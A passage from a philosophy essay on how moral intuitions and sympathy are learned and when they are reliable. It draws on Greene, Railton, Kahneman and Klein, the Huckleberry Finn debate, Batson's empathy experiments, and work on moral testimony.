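According to Greene, a reliable intuition requires good data and a good trainer. Good data are past cases that are representative of the cases a person will later judge. Someone who learns to fish in the Caribbean can probably manage in the Mediterranean, but her experience won't prepare her for ice fishing in Manitoba. A good trainer is a source of feedback that fits the values a person wants her judgments to serve. That feedback can come from a teacher, from pain or from other people's disapproval. If the fisher wants tasty fish but her instructor praises her only for big ones, she will learn the wrong lesson even if she never leaves the Caribbean.

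The sated rat that keeps pressing a lever for food is relying on a value it learned while hungry. Long training makes such mistakes harder to correct. If a rat's usual food starts to make it sick a few hours after eating, a rat with little training soon stops, but one with a firm habit may stop only after several bouts of nausea.

Greene also imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow, deadly poison that it can't detect. Each meal is a good sample of the next, so the rat's data are fine. But its feedback is wrong, because every meal tastes good and the rat never feels anything that counts against eating. A rat with an internal map of its maze would head for the food just as eagerly. If it understood English, though, someone could tell it about the poison and it could add this to its map, whereas a rat guided by urges couldn't use the warning.

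Careful deliberation doesn't necessarily solve either problem. A person who weighs her feelings against one another without knowing which she learned badly may end up with a compromise between accurate and misleading feelings.

### Disputes between groups

Greene thinks moral intuitions work fairly well within a group, where the usual problem is that people put themselves first. Children get plenty of practice at not hitting, stealing or breaking promises, and their victims complain when they fail.

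Learned moral feelings can be unreliable in disputes between groups. People have plenty of experience and consistent feedback, but much of that feedback is approval from their own side. Someone may learn that believing in climate change, or doubting it, makes life unpleasant in her community. She can pick up feelings about abortion or capital punishment in the same way, regardless of the harm these practices do or prevent.

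He adds that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. If there is a fact of the matter, this is true of any two people who contradict each other, but not of a whole population. If nine in ten people condemn a practice and one defends it, perhaps only the one is wrong. Disagreement shows that some people's feelings have misled them, but finding out whose requires looking at how each side acquired its feelings.

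Greene also rewrites the story of the defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury. Her client belongs to a disadvantaged minority. In Greene's version, the prosecutor has the same kind of skill but is even better at reading the jurors, and he subtly plays on their racial fears until they convict an innocent man. The original story makes attunement look morally good because the more attuned lawyer happens to be on the right side.

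Both philosophers accept that experience can undo group prejudice, as it did when people discovered that they had gay friends and colleagues. Greene suggests that attitudes to race have changed more slowly because racially prejudiced people can more easily avoid the experience that would correct them. Gay people are born into every kind of family, including hostile ones, but a white couple with strong racial biases will not unexpectedly have a Black child.

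### What the footbridge reaction was trained on

Philosophers often test a moral principle by asking whether its implications feel acceptable in imaginary cases. Greene objects that such cases are unlike anything people have learned from, so their intuitions "give the right answers to the wrong questions". In the footbridge case, a violent shove will by stipulation have the best possible outcome, but people still feel their learned recoil from shoving, much as the rat still has an urge to press the lever after it has eaten.

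Greene makes the same point about slavery. Critics of utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise overall happiness, object that it would endorse slavery if slavery made a society happier. He asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life to own one for the other half. If nobody would, a society in which slavery maximised happiness would be so unlike any real one that our horror of real slavery is a poor guide to it.

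The footbridge case may also resemble the poisoned food case. Adults punish a child who shoves someone, but seldom punish her for failing to prevent an accident. This teaches her to care more about harm she causes than harm she allows. Whether this is bad training depends on whether that difference matters morally. People who disagree about the footbridge disagree about that, so nobody can judge the training without making some moral assumptions.

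Greene's own view also depends on such assumptions. He admits that "more happiness is better" is a kind of intuition, but points out that it concerns the value of an outcome rather than a type of action. It therefore doesn't depend on what shoving usually leads to. This protects it from one source of error but doesn't show that only outcomes matter.

### What kind of person would push?

Railton thinks people's reaction to the footbridge case is more perceptive than a habit would be. They imagine how the push would look to others and how the person who pushed would live with it afterwards, and they sense, as his students did, that someone who could do it easily shouldn't be trusted.

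Railton also gave the students a case called Bus, in which a suicide bomber runs at a crowded bus as its doors close. A passenger who is getting off can shove a large man into the bomber, which will kill the man but save five people on board. This takes the same kind of force as the footbridge case, yet 70% said the passenger should do it. If a friend had done it, 41% would trust the friend more and 20% would trust the friend less. When he asked which potential victims had felt closest when they pictured the scene, 53% named the five on the bus, whereas 58% had named the man in the footbridge case. Railton suggests that a threat shared by everyone makes the shove feel like group self-defence.

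This was another informal classroom poll, and Bus differs from the footbridge case in many ways. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that people simply recoil from shoving. Greene replies that people may still recoil in Bus but find the reaction easier to override.

Railton also argues, less convincingly, that the aversion to pushing the man off the footbridge is more than a habit because it persists. Habits fade when they stop working, so a man whose cellar light stays broken for weeks will eventually stop flipping the switch. But people who have thought about the footbridge for years still find pushing worse than diverting the trolley. By contrast, 62% of his students at first opposed programming a self-driving car to kill its rider in order to save five pedestrians. After he asked whose point of view they had imagined, 57% supported it, and 63% did a week later. However,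 the man on the cellar stairs gets feedback every time he flips the switch, while philosophers have never pushed anyone and seen the result. A learned aversion could persist for lack of new outcomes, so its persistence doesn't show that it is more than a habit.

The two accounts have similar practical implications. If a feeling indicates who is callous but not whether the five should be left to die, it is close to what Greene means by a right answer to the wrong question.

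Greene and Railton also agree about the limits of learning. Greene quotes Railton's 2014 remark that statistical learning and empathy "are not magic". Railton says they provide only a defeasible reason for belief, and if a person's experience is unrepresentative or biased, her responses will be too. Greene concludes that he and Railton differ in emphasis. Railton mentions the limits as a caution after a favourable account of intuition, whereas Greene thinks they should come first, because he believes the main task of moral philosophy is to resolve disagreements. A person deciding how to treat a colleague has more reason to share Railton's optimism than a person deciding what to think about capital punishment.

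*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* is stricter with philosophers, and argues that they must defend any intuition they use as a premise, even if it came from sophisticated learning. A buyer whose only dealings with people from a certain town ended in fraud might rationally become wary of everyone who lives there, and still be wrong about most of them. To defend her wariness, she would have to address whether her sample was representative, as well as how well she learned from it. Railton accepts part of this, since he recommends that people compare their intuitions and try to understand where they came from.

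### Conditions for expert intuition

Psychologists have reached similar conclusions about professional judgment. Daniel Kahneman documented errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agree that skilled intuition needs an environment with valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, but a share price probably already reflects any public information that could predict it, which leaves traders few valid cues to learn. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers that expertise emerges only under certain conditions.

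In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein recount the case of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true. Moral suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. A manager who distrusts a loyal employee may treat him so coldly that he stops being loyal, and then conclude that she was right about him all along.

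Expertise also varies from task to task. Auditors who are good at checking what customers owe a company may be much worse at spotting fraud. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite found expertise in livestock judges and test pilots, but poor performance in court judges and personnel selectors. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether someone has good moral intuitions in general. A nurse might be quick to notice when a patient feels humiliated but misjudge which of her colleagues is lying.

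People also can't rely on how sure they feel. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell how each would do. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as certain about each candidate afterward. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, not on how good it is. A buyer may feel intense unease because she has had many bad experiences, but she can't tell from the feeling whether those experiences were representative.

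These conditions apply most easily to feelings that predict what people will do or suffer, because later events can prove such feelings wrong. A building's collapse can show that the commander was right to worry, but no comparable event can establish whether a lie was justified.

### Empathy and the nearest victim

People learn from harm to others only if that harm affects them emotionally, so a bias in empathy also biases the feedback they learn from. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on people who are close, similar or identifiable and neglects everyone else, however numerous.

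One of his examples is an experiment that Daniel Batson and his colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed help more or had waited longer. Most of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, while most of those asked to stay objective did not.

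Suppose that moving Sheri up the queue is worth +1 to her and −0.5 to each of three children who have to wait longer, for a total of −0.5. If the person deciding feels all of Sheri's relief but only a tenth of the other children's distress, the outcome feels like +0.85. Under the update rule, that person would then learn that jumping the queue is good, and more experience of the same kind would only strengthen the lesson.

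Bloom's critics reply that he defines empathy narrowly, as feeling what someone else feels. He instead recommends compassion guided by reasoning, which means caring about people without sharing their pain. But compassion is also a feeling, so his argument does not favour a judge without feelings. The preference for identifiable victims may also be small. When Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the available experiments in 2016, they found a correlation of only 0.05 between presenting an identifiable victim and people's willingness to help.

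People may also limit their empathy on purpose. In 2011, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne reported that participants felt less compassion for eight children than for one, but only when they expected to be asked for money. Apparently, they were holding back a feeling that might cost them money. If so, they can care about larger groups, but they learn nothing from those groups' suffering while they avoid caring.

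### Feelings that a community disapproves of

In *Love and Knowledge* (1989), the philosopher Alison Jaggar calls emotions that break with a society's expectations "outlaw emotions". People in subordinate positions often have them because existing arrangements burden them most. For example, a person of colour may feel angry at a racist joke when everyone else is laughing, and a woman may feel uneasy or afraid when men expect their sexual banter to flatter her. Jaggar thinks such feelings can be the first sign of coercion or injustice that the accepted description of a situation conceals.

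In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes the case of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had happened and said she had left for personal reasons. Her claim failed. She then met other women with similar stories, and the activists who took up her case settled on the name "sexual harassment".

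Greene's two requirements help explain why feelings like Wood's deserve attention. Unlike the people who dismissed the harm, she had experienced it directly. Her distress also can't have come from a wish for approval, because the people around her rewarded women for putting up with such treatment. A feeling that persists despite social pressure is more likely to come from something else, and the harm itself is an obvious possibility.

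But people can also have unwelcome feelings when they have suffered no injustice. A man who has always enjoyed deference may be furious when a new employer treats him as an equal, and his colleagues may disapprove of his fury. His loss is real, but he hasn't been wronged. Jaggar doesn't claim that every outlaw emotion is appropriate. Such feelings are a reason to investigate, particularly when many people in the same position report them independently.

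### Testing a feeling

People can use unreliable feelings by learning which ones to set aside. Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, suggests looking for warning signs, such as embarrassment about the feeling, doubt, a bad mood with no apparent reason, or a clash with other beliefs. He imagines Amina, who has 1,000 moral emotions, of which 800 fit the situation and 200 don't. She is embarrassed by 160 of those that don't fit and by 40 of those that do. If she ignores every emotion that embarrasses her, she is left with 760 that fit and 40 that don't, which raises the share of her beliefs that are true from 80% to 95%.

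The improvement is so large because Hutton assumes that embarrassment accompanies 80% of Amina's mistaken emotions and only 5% of her accurate ones. If the figures were 40% and 20%, she would improve only to about 84%. People also learn embarrassment from their community. Someone raised to despise gay people may feel no embarrassment about despising them. A woman who has learned to be ashamed of her anger at sexual banter would dismiss an accurate feeling. Hutton acknowledges that a bad upbringing can make his method fail.

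A person can check for this by asking what cases she learned both the feeling and the embarrassment from, what feedback she got and from whom, and whether the present case resembles those cases in the ways that matter.

A buyer should give her unease about a seller considerable weight if she has made many deals, including some with sellers who worried her, and has found out how they went. If she always walks away when she feels uneasy, she can't have discovered which of her worries were false alarms. If she picked up her wariness from colleagues' jokes about foreigners, her feedback came from the colleagues rather than from the deals. If she is now dealing with someone from a place where a direct answer would be rude, a hurried reply about delivery dates may not mean what it meant before. In these last three cases, her unease may still justify calling one of the seller's former customers,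 but she should give more weight to what the customer says than to the feeling.

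## What do cases of sympathy overriding moral belief show?

It is hard to know what to do when a feeling conflicts with a firm moral belief and there is no time to investigate where the feeling came from. Philosophers usually discuss this conflict through an episode in Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), in which Huck can't bring himself to do what he believes is his duty.

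### Huck and the slave hunters

Huck Finn, who is 13 or 14, has run away from his violent father. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who escaped from slavery after overhearing that his owner, Miss Watson, planned to sell him. In chapter 16 they think they are close to Illinois, where slavery is illegal. Jim talks excitedly about freedom and says he will save up to buy his wife and then their two children. If the children's owner won't sell, he will get an abolitionist to steal them.

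Huck is appalled. He grew up in Missouri among people who treat slaves as property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels "light as a feather". As he sets off in the canoe, Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Huck feels sick but keeps going. Then two armed men hunting runaway slaves ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out. He says the man is white, and keeps them away from the raft by leading them to believe that the man is his father and has smallpox.

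Huck returns to the raft convinced that he has done wrong because he is weak. He reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides that from now on he will do whatever is easiest at the time.

### Bennett's three consciences

Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) brought the episode into philosophy. Bennett uses "sympathy" for every kind of fellow feeling and insists that it is not a moral judgment. He points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in: Miss Watson has been good to Huck, and Jim's children belong to a man Huck doesn't even know. Huck has only a sick feeling and a loss of energy on the other side, and it never occurs to him that nobody can own a person.

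Bennett compares Huck with two real people. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told a group of SS generals that they had remained "decent fellows" through the mass killing. Bennett takes him to mean that he felt sympathy for the victims and overrode it on principle, which gave him nausea and stomach cramps. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, apparently felt no such conflict. He taught that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saints in heaven will rejoice to see it. Bennett considers this morality even worse than Himmler's.

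Bennett concludes that people should use sympathy to check their principles and principles to check their sympathy. Huck could have revised the morality he had learned, but he thought he had to either obey it or give up morality altogether. Bennett's example of such a revision is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. He thinks people also need principles, because anyone's sympathies can fail in moments of anger or depression. Sympathy can also be wrong. For example, a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor shouldn't send the doctor away out of pity.

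This is sensible advice, but people can't use it to decide whether to follow sympathy or principle in a particular case. Huck and the mother are equally sure what their duty is, and both feel a strong pull away from it. Bennett acknowledges this difficulty, noting that nobody can coherently call their own moral principles bad, although anyone can suspect that some of them need improving.

His account of Himmler is also doubtful. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever felt sympathy for his victims. Holton points out that in the same speech Himmler said the SS should be decent to "those of our own blood and to no one else", and called it a crime to worry about anyone else. Himmler already had the stomach pains in 1928, long before the killings, and attributed them to the strain of disciplining himself.

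If Holton is right, Himmler resembles Edwards more than Huck, and this limits what Bennett's remedy can do. Sympathy can correct a person's principles only if he still feels it, and believing that certain people don't count may stop him from feeling any for them.

### What is Huck responding to?

On Bennett's account, Huck seems to do the right thing by luck. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) observes that this account also makes the triumph of sympathy a triumph of irrationality over reason. The philosopher James Montmarquet argues that Huck deserves no praise, because he doesn't believe he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this argument and holds that Huck's response is praiseworthy even without that belief.

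An impulse that was right only by luck would also be useless as evidence. If Huck would have told the same lie to protect anyone, even a murderer, his reluctance to betray Jim would not indicate whether betraying him was wrong.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck's feeling is much more discerning than that. During their journey, Huck keeps noticing things that amount to "the message that Jim is a person, just like him". He never thinks this through, and his conscious beliefs about slavery don't change. But according to Arpaly, he fails to hand Jim over largely because he has come to see that Jim is a person, and Jim's being a person is also what makes handing him over wrong.

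This fits Arpaly's general account of moral worth, on which a person deserves moral credit for a right action if the reasons that move her to do it are the reasons that make it right. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only to protect his reputation, does the right thing but earns no moral credit, because his reputation isn't what makes honesty right. On this account, Huck earns credit even though he thinks he is doing wrong. Arpaly accepts that Huck has racist attitudes, but thinks they are shallow compared with his concern for Jim.

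Arpaly also argues that it can be rational to act against one's best judgment, meaning one's considered view of what to do. In one of her examples, a chemistry student called Emily firmly believes that she should finish her doctorate. But she becomes restless and unhappy because of things that really do make the course wrong for her, given what she wants and believes. She eventually leaves and thinks she is being irrational. Arpaly thinks that leaving is more rational than staying, because Emily's feelings were a response to reasons she had overlooked when she judged that she should stay.

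The novel offers a test of Arpaly's reading. Jim's children are people just as much as Jim is, yet Huck shows no sympathy for them. Clarke (2020) points out in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that Huck sympathises with the man who owns them. Arpaly could reply that Huck has never spent time with the children, so he hasn't had the experiences that changed how he saw their father. But then Huck's sympathy registers that someone is a person only if he knows them well.

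Clarke's main evidence comes from the end of the book. Slave hunters have captured Jim, and a local family is holding him in a cabin. Huck decides to free him even if it means going to hell. Freeing him would be easy, but Huck's friend Tom Sawyer wants an escape like those in adventure novels. The boys hide part of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. This goes on for three weeks. Huck raises only practical objections, and is delighted with how well the candlestick worked. Clarke concludes that Huck's principles often shape his sympathies, so his sympathies can't reliably check those principles. He thinks the book teaches that conscious moral deliberation is important.

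Holton sets these chapters aside because they seem to stop portraying Huck's psychology carefully. Literary scholars often read them as an allegory of American race relations after the Civil War. But Clarke's point about the children depends only on chapter 16. If a person's principles completely determined whom he felt sorry for, he could learn nothing from his sympathy that he couldn't have worked out from the principles. It would be like the unease a buyer feels only because of a contract clause she has already taken into account.

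### Did Huck believe he was doing wrong?

Holton questions whether Huck's feeling conflicts with a settled belief. He calls the ability Arpaly attributes to Huck "moral blindsight", after a condition in which people can avoid obstacles they apparently aren't aware of seeing.

The philosopher Zoë Johnson King argues that Huck couldn't deserve credit for such an ability. If he doesn't know he is doing the right thing, he does it by accident, and nobody deserves credit for an accident. Holton replies with an example about bicycles. To turn without skidding, a cyclist first has to turn the handlebars briefly in the opposite direction. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but they have learned to do it reliably, so it isn't an accident. Similarly, a person might have learned to feel reluctant at the right moments without knowing that the reluctance was a response to moral reasons.

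Holton still doubts that Huck is like the cyclist. The cyclist's movement is too quick to notice, whereas Huck knows that he is protecting Jim and agonises about it. He also knows that he and Jim trust each other, which should give him some idea that protecting Jim is good. And when people deceive themselves about morality, it is usually to make themselves look better, not worse.

Twain seems to have seen Huck as uncertain. He performed the episode on a reading tour that began in 1895, and among the lines he added was one in which Huck, when Jim calls out to him, says he "couldn't seem to tell whether [he] was doing right or doing wrong". Twain planned to introduce the reading as a collision between "a sound heart" and "a deformed conscience". Holton concludes that Huck's sympathy had already given him a moral view of his own, which competed with the one he had been taught. He compares sympathy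 to sight. People normally believe what they see without deciding to, and sympathy similarly pushes them towards moral beliefs, though they can resist.

Twain added these lines about ten years after publishing the novel, so they are weaker evidence about the original Huck, who returns to the raft saying he knew very well he had done wrong. In both versions, though, Huck's feeling that he can't betray Jim comes before he can give any reason not to.

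Because Huck is fictional, he can show only that such a case is conceivable. Twain also described a real one from his childhood. When he was ten, he saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at his head, merely for doing something awkwardly. Twain thought the man had a right to kill his slave, but the act seemed "somehow wrong", though he couldn't have explained why. He published this memory more than 50 years later, when he had long since rejected slavery. He also wrote that nobody in the village approved of the killing, so he may have picked up his neighbours' disapproval.

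Other real examples are hard to find. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder suggest Oskar Schindler, as portrayed in the film *Schindler's List*. On their reading, he rescues his Jewish workers while still thinking of himself as a cynical businessman. Holton replies that the film is based on a book that draws on interviews with people who worked for Schindler. In the book, Schindler is disgusted by an SS raid even before he buys his factory, and he knows why he is saving people.

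### Is tracking reasons enough?

Like Arpaly, the philosopher Karen Jones thinks feelings can pick up reasons that a person's judgment has missed. Mackenzie explains that, for Jones, these can be reasons the person isn't aware of or can't articulate, so it need not be irrational to act on an emotion that conflicts with a considered judgment. Tappolet reaches a similar view from her theory that emotions are perceptions of value. Someone who acts on compassion against her better judgment is responding to how things appear to her, much as a pedestrian who believes a road is closed still jumps back when she sees a car.

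But Jones thinks rational agency takes more than tracking reasons. A guard dog may bark reliably at burglars, but it can't ask whether a particular visitor is a good reason to bark. Rational agents can treat reasons as reasons, and Jones thinks this commits them to habits of "reflective self-monitoring".

Mackenzie adds that such monitoring need not involve reasoning from principles. In her example, a mother shopping with a difficult toddler is about to lose her temper. She may feel ashamed of her irritation, or see how boring the trip is for the child, and become more patient. If she notices that this keeps happening, she may arrange to shop alone. People also rely on others to tell them when a feeling is out of proportion.

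Huck does the reverse when he decides to stop thinking about right and wrong. This does little harm while he is alone with Jim, but it leaves him with no way to resist Tom.

Setman (2022), in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, raises a related problem about responsibility. If a person's feelings respond to the right reasons only because of a fortunate upbringing, it is hard to see why anyone should blame those who were less fortunate. Huck got to know Jim on a raft, far from his neighbours, and most boys in his town never had that chance. Setman answers that praise and blame are part of the training that makes people responsive to reasons. In Huck's Missouri, however, people would have blamed him for helping Jim, and so taught him to ignore a feeling that was right.

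These are objections to calling Huck fully rational or responsible, and they don't show that his feeling is worthless as evidence. A dog's bark can be good evidence of a burglar even though the dog can't reflect on its reasons for barking.

### The sick child on the waiting list

Readers trust Huck's sympathy because they already know that slavery is wrong. To see whether sympathy is trustworthy in general, we also need cases in which it overrides a correct moral belief. One such case is the experiment about Sheri, the girl on a waiting list for treatment, which Daniel Batson and his colleagues reported in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995).

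Participants knew that moving Sheri up the list would displace children who were sicker or had waited longer. According to Peterson, 73% of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up anyway, compared with a minority of the others.

In another experiment in the same paper, participants acted as supervisors who assigned other people to tasks. The researchers led some participants to feel empathy for one of the workers, and these participants were more likely to favour that worker. Yet those who showed favouritism agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral. Like Huck, they let sympathy override a moral belief they still held, though in their case the belief was right.

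Arpaly's account of moral worth helps explain the difference. Sheri's suffering is a reason to help her, so a participant who feels for her is responding to something that matters. But other children on the list had stronger claims, and the researchers had not asked the participant to imagine their feelings. A feeling can reflect one good reason without reflecting the balance of reasons. This problem doesn't arise in Huck's case, because Miss Watson's claim to own Jim has no moral weight.

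Peterson cautions that the experiment used a fairly small sample of American students. It also measured sympathy and compassion rather than whether participants shared Sheri's feelings. And ignoring a norm of fairness isn't always wrong. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, participants could divide real money between themselves and another person. After the researchers encouraged them to empathise with someone who was suffering, they gave away over 70% of their money, well above an equal split. They gave up their own money, whereas the participants who helped Sheri disadvantaged other sick children.

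### How often is sympathy right?

Whether sympathy should override a moral belief depends on how reliable each is. Suppose a person is deciding whether to help someone, and sympathy is wrong 30% of the time. Suppose also that these errors are no more likely when the person's moral beliefs are wrong than when they are right. The table compares a community whose moral beliefs are mostly sound with one whose beliefs are mostly bad.

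| | Beliefs wrong in 10% of cases | Beliefs wrong in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only sympathy is right | 7% | 56% |
| Only the belief is right | 27% | 6% |
| Share of conflicts in which sympathy is right | about 21% | about 90% |

When sympathy conflicts with moral belief, people in the first community should usually follow their beliefs, while people in the second should usually follow sympathy, even though it is no more reliable there than in the first. Huck can't tell from how certain he feels which kind of community he lives in, since people in both may be equally sure of their principles.

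Huck does have other evidence. Clarke notes that white people in Missouri disagreed about how owners should treat slaves, and that Huck strongly disapproves of sales that split up families. Huck could have asked why it was wrong to separate a family but also wrong to help Jim reunite his. This would have been the kind of mutual correction Bennett recommends, because sympathy would have prompted the question and a principle Huck already held would have helped him answer it.

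The figures also rest on the assumption that bad beliefs don't weaken sympathy, but Huck's indifference to Jim's children suggests they can. If sympathy failed in 90% of the cases in which the second community's beliefs were wrong, it would conflict with a wrong belief in only 8% of all cases, instead of 56%. Members of the community would then feel comfortable with most of their mistakes, so the absence of conflict would give them little reassurance that their beliefs were right.

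Some people do care about those outside their own group. Law and colleagues (2026) compared two unusually generous groups with similar members of the public. The groups were effective altruists, who use evidence to decide how to help strangers most, and people who had donated an organ to a stranger. The researchers suggest that empathy and reasoning may work together to reduce bias towards one's own group. This fits Bennett's view, though the comparison can't show that either empathy or reasoning made these people generous.

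Huck's case shows that a feeling can be right when a moral belief is wrong, and Batson's experiments show that the reverse also happens. Neither can show how often sympathy is right when it conflicts with moral belief, because Twain chose a situation in which sympathy would be right and Batson's team designed situations in which acting on it would be unfair.

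## Can what a feeling teaches be passed on in words?

The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has started to wonder whether it is wrong. Eleanor asks a friend whose judgment is usually good instead of thinking it through herself. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it only because the friend said so. Many philosophers find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd if she asked the same friend for directions.

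People can't have every experience that might teach them about right and wrong, so they often have to rely on what others tell them. Huck came to sympathise with Jim by living with him on a raft. If a trustworthy adult had simply told Huck that helping Jim was right, he might have believed it without feeling any sympathy. Philosophers have mostly asked whether it is proper to rely on moral testimony, which is another person's word that something is right or wrong. A separate question is how much people can pass on in words of what they have learned from a feeling.

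### Why directions seem different

Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines a tourist on his way to a boxing match. His friend Ruth tells him that the stadium is on 21st Street, and he heads there. She then tells him that it is wrong to watch boxing, and he goes back to his hotel. Only the second response seems strange. He could tell someone else, "It's on 21st Street. Ruth told me," without sounding odd, but if he said, "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me," he would seem to be joking.

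The oddity is clearest when the listener takes only the verdict. Sometimes, though, he can work out the reason too. Suppose a man thinks that eating fish is wrong if they feel pain, and knows that an expert on animal pain agrees. If she tells him that eating fish is wrong, he can infer that fish feel pain and draw the moral conclusion himself. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, similarly contrasts two ways of consulting a priest. Asking him what to value in the first place seems much more troubling than asking him how to weigh honesty against honouring one's parents when one already values both.

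People outside philosophy also treat moral testimony differently from other testimony. For *Why don’t we trust moral testimony?*, Andow (2019) asked 301 people online whether they would know something if they had only a friend's word for it. On a scale from −100 (definitely don't know) to 100 (definitely do know), the average was 47 for the claim that a painting is large but −22 for the claim that an action is immoral. When participants imagined relying on firsthand experience, the averages were 46 and 37. They also thought that people disagree and deceive one another more about morality than about size, but each of these beliefs accounted for only about 5% or 6% of the gap between the two testimony ratings.

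### Does moral testimony supply knowledge?

Fletcher adopts Robert Hopkins's distinction between two complaints about moral testimony. Unavailability pessimists think such testimony does not give the listener moral knowledge. Unusability pessimists think it can, but that the listener should not use that knowledge.

Moral testimony could not pass on knowledge if there were no moral knowledge, for instance because moral claims only express feelings. It might also fail if listeners couldn't tell who the moral experts were or whether they were being honest. Howell doubts that this is the main problem. It is reasonable to defer to climate experts, even though most people can't check the research themselves and some who talk about the climate have motives to mislead.

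He also imagines a man with amnesia who has lost his moral beliefs and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would seem odd for the man to take up that belief again just because he once held it, even though he could sensibly trust his former self about his wife's name and has no reason to suspect a lie.

If the unusability pessimists are right, Eleanor's friend may well have given her moral information, since a reliable friend's verdict makes it more likely that eating meat is wrong. The pessimists' complaint must then be about something she doesn't gain along with the verdict.

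### What does Eleanor lack?

One answer appeals to moral understanding. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses the view that people should try to gain and use such understanding instead of trusting testimony. On Hills's account, as Howell sets it out, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in her own words. She can also reason from the reasons to the conclusion that it is wrong and back again, and can do the same in similar cases.

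Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that instantly answers moral questions. It might tell a user that hurting animals that can't reason is wrong, but the user might still have no idea what to think about hurting animals that have no concept of themselves. People can now ask chatbots such questions. Chatbots make mistakes but usually give reasons, so their users may understand more than they would from a bare yes or no.

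Hills also thinks people need understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons. Howell replies that a girl who learns from her priest that lying is wrong can tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that even if testimony provides knowledge but not understanding, it may be less than ideal without being bad, since Eleanor would not understand any more about meat if she ignored her friend.

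Understanding isn't all that matters, either. Howell describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has fitting feelings but can't explain her actions well. He finds something admirable in her that is missing in Urkel, a master of moral theory who has no moral intuitions and has to ask the app whether causing needless pain is bad. Fileva (2022) points out in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that most philosophers rely on intuitions about trolley cases that they can't explain. If relying on such intuitions is acceptable, a lack of understanding can't be the whole problem with Eleanor's belief.

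Fletcher thinks the right feeling is missing when someone accepts a moral verdict on another person's word. People feel anger or resentment in response to what someone has done, which a bare verdict doesn't describe. Someone who hears only that Colin is admirable may believe it, but has nothing to admire him for. Knowing the facts doesn't always help. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty already knows everything relevant about it and then accepts an expert's word that it is wrong. Her old feelings will probably remain, so she won't blame the people responsible for executions, even though she believes they deserve it.

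This explanation also covers judgments outside morality. It is odd to call a painting beautiful or a food disgusting purely because someone else said so, but it is not odd to believe someone who says that the Spanish word "soñoliento" means sleepy. Unlike translations, judgments of beauty and disgust are closely tied to feelings. Fileva objects that people often make moral judgments without the matching emotion. Someone may judge a disaster in a distant country terrible without being upset by it, and nobody thinks she has reached her judgment improperly.

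Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, argues that testimony can justify feelings such as approval and disapproval. Suppose Wei, a reliable witness, reports seeing someone do something wrong, while Xiao, who is just as reliable, reports only seeing someone do something. Wei's report gives a listener more reason to disapprove than Xiao's does. The reports differ only in the word "wrong", so that word must provide the extra reason. If a more reliable witness calls the act monstrous, the listener has an even stronger reason, and Wodak thinks it can be strong enough to justify disapproval.

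The same reasoning might seem to imply that hearing about a funny joke gives people a reason to laugh. Wodak replies that the comparison does not produce the same intuition in this case. Even if he is right, Fletcher could be right too, because people can have a good reason to feel something without feeling it. Wodak also restricts his defence to mild, general attitudes. It is harder to see how a listener could feel guilt or resentment without knowing what anyone had done.

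Howell's own explanation appeals to virtue. A generous person is disposed to give, feels good about giving and believes she should, and each of these strengthens the others. A belief taken from an app may have no connection with the user's feelings or habits. A psychopath could learn from Google Morals that suffering is bad and still not care about it. Howell still allows for deference, since many people would act worse if they relied on themselves. But he thinks the need to defer often reveals a flaw in character, and that deferring may do nothing to repair it.

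Fileva answers that falling short of an ideal doesn't make a method improper. A wise person would have both good reasons and fitting emotions, but people accept moral beliefs that rest on only one. The problem, she argues, is that Eleanor relies on someone else's understanding and feelings instead of her own.

### Is it wrong to ask?

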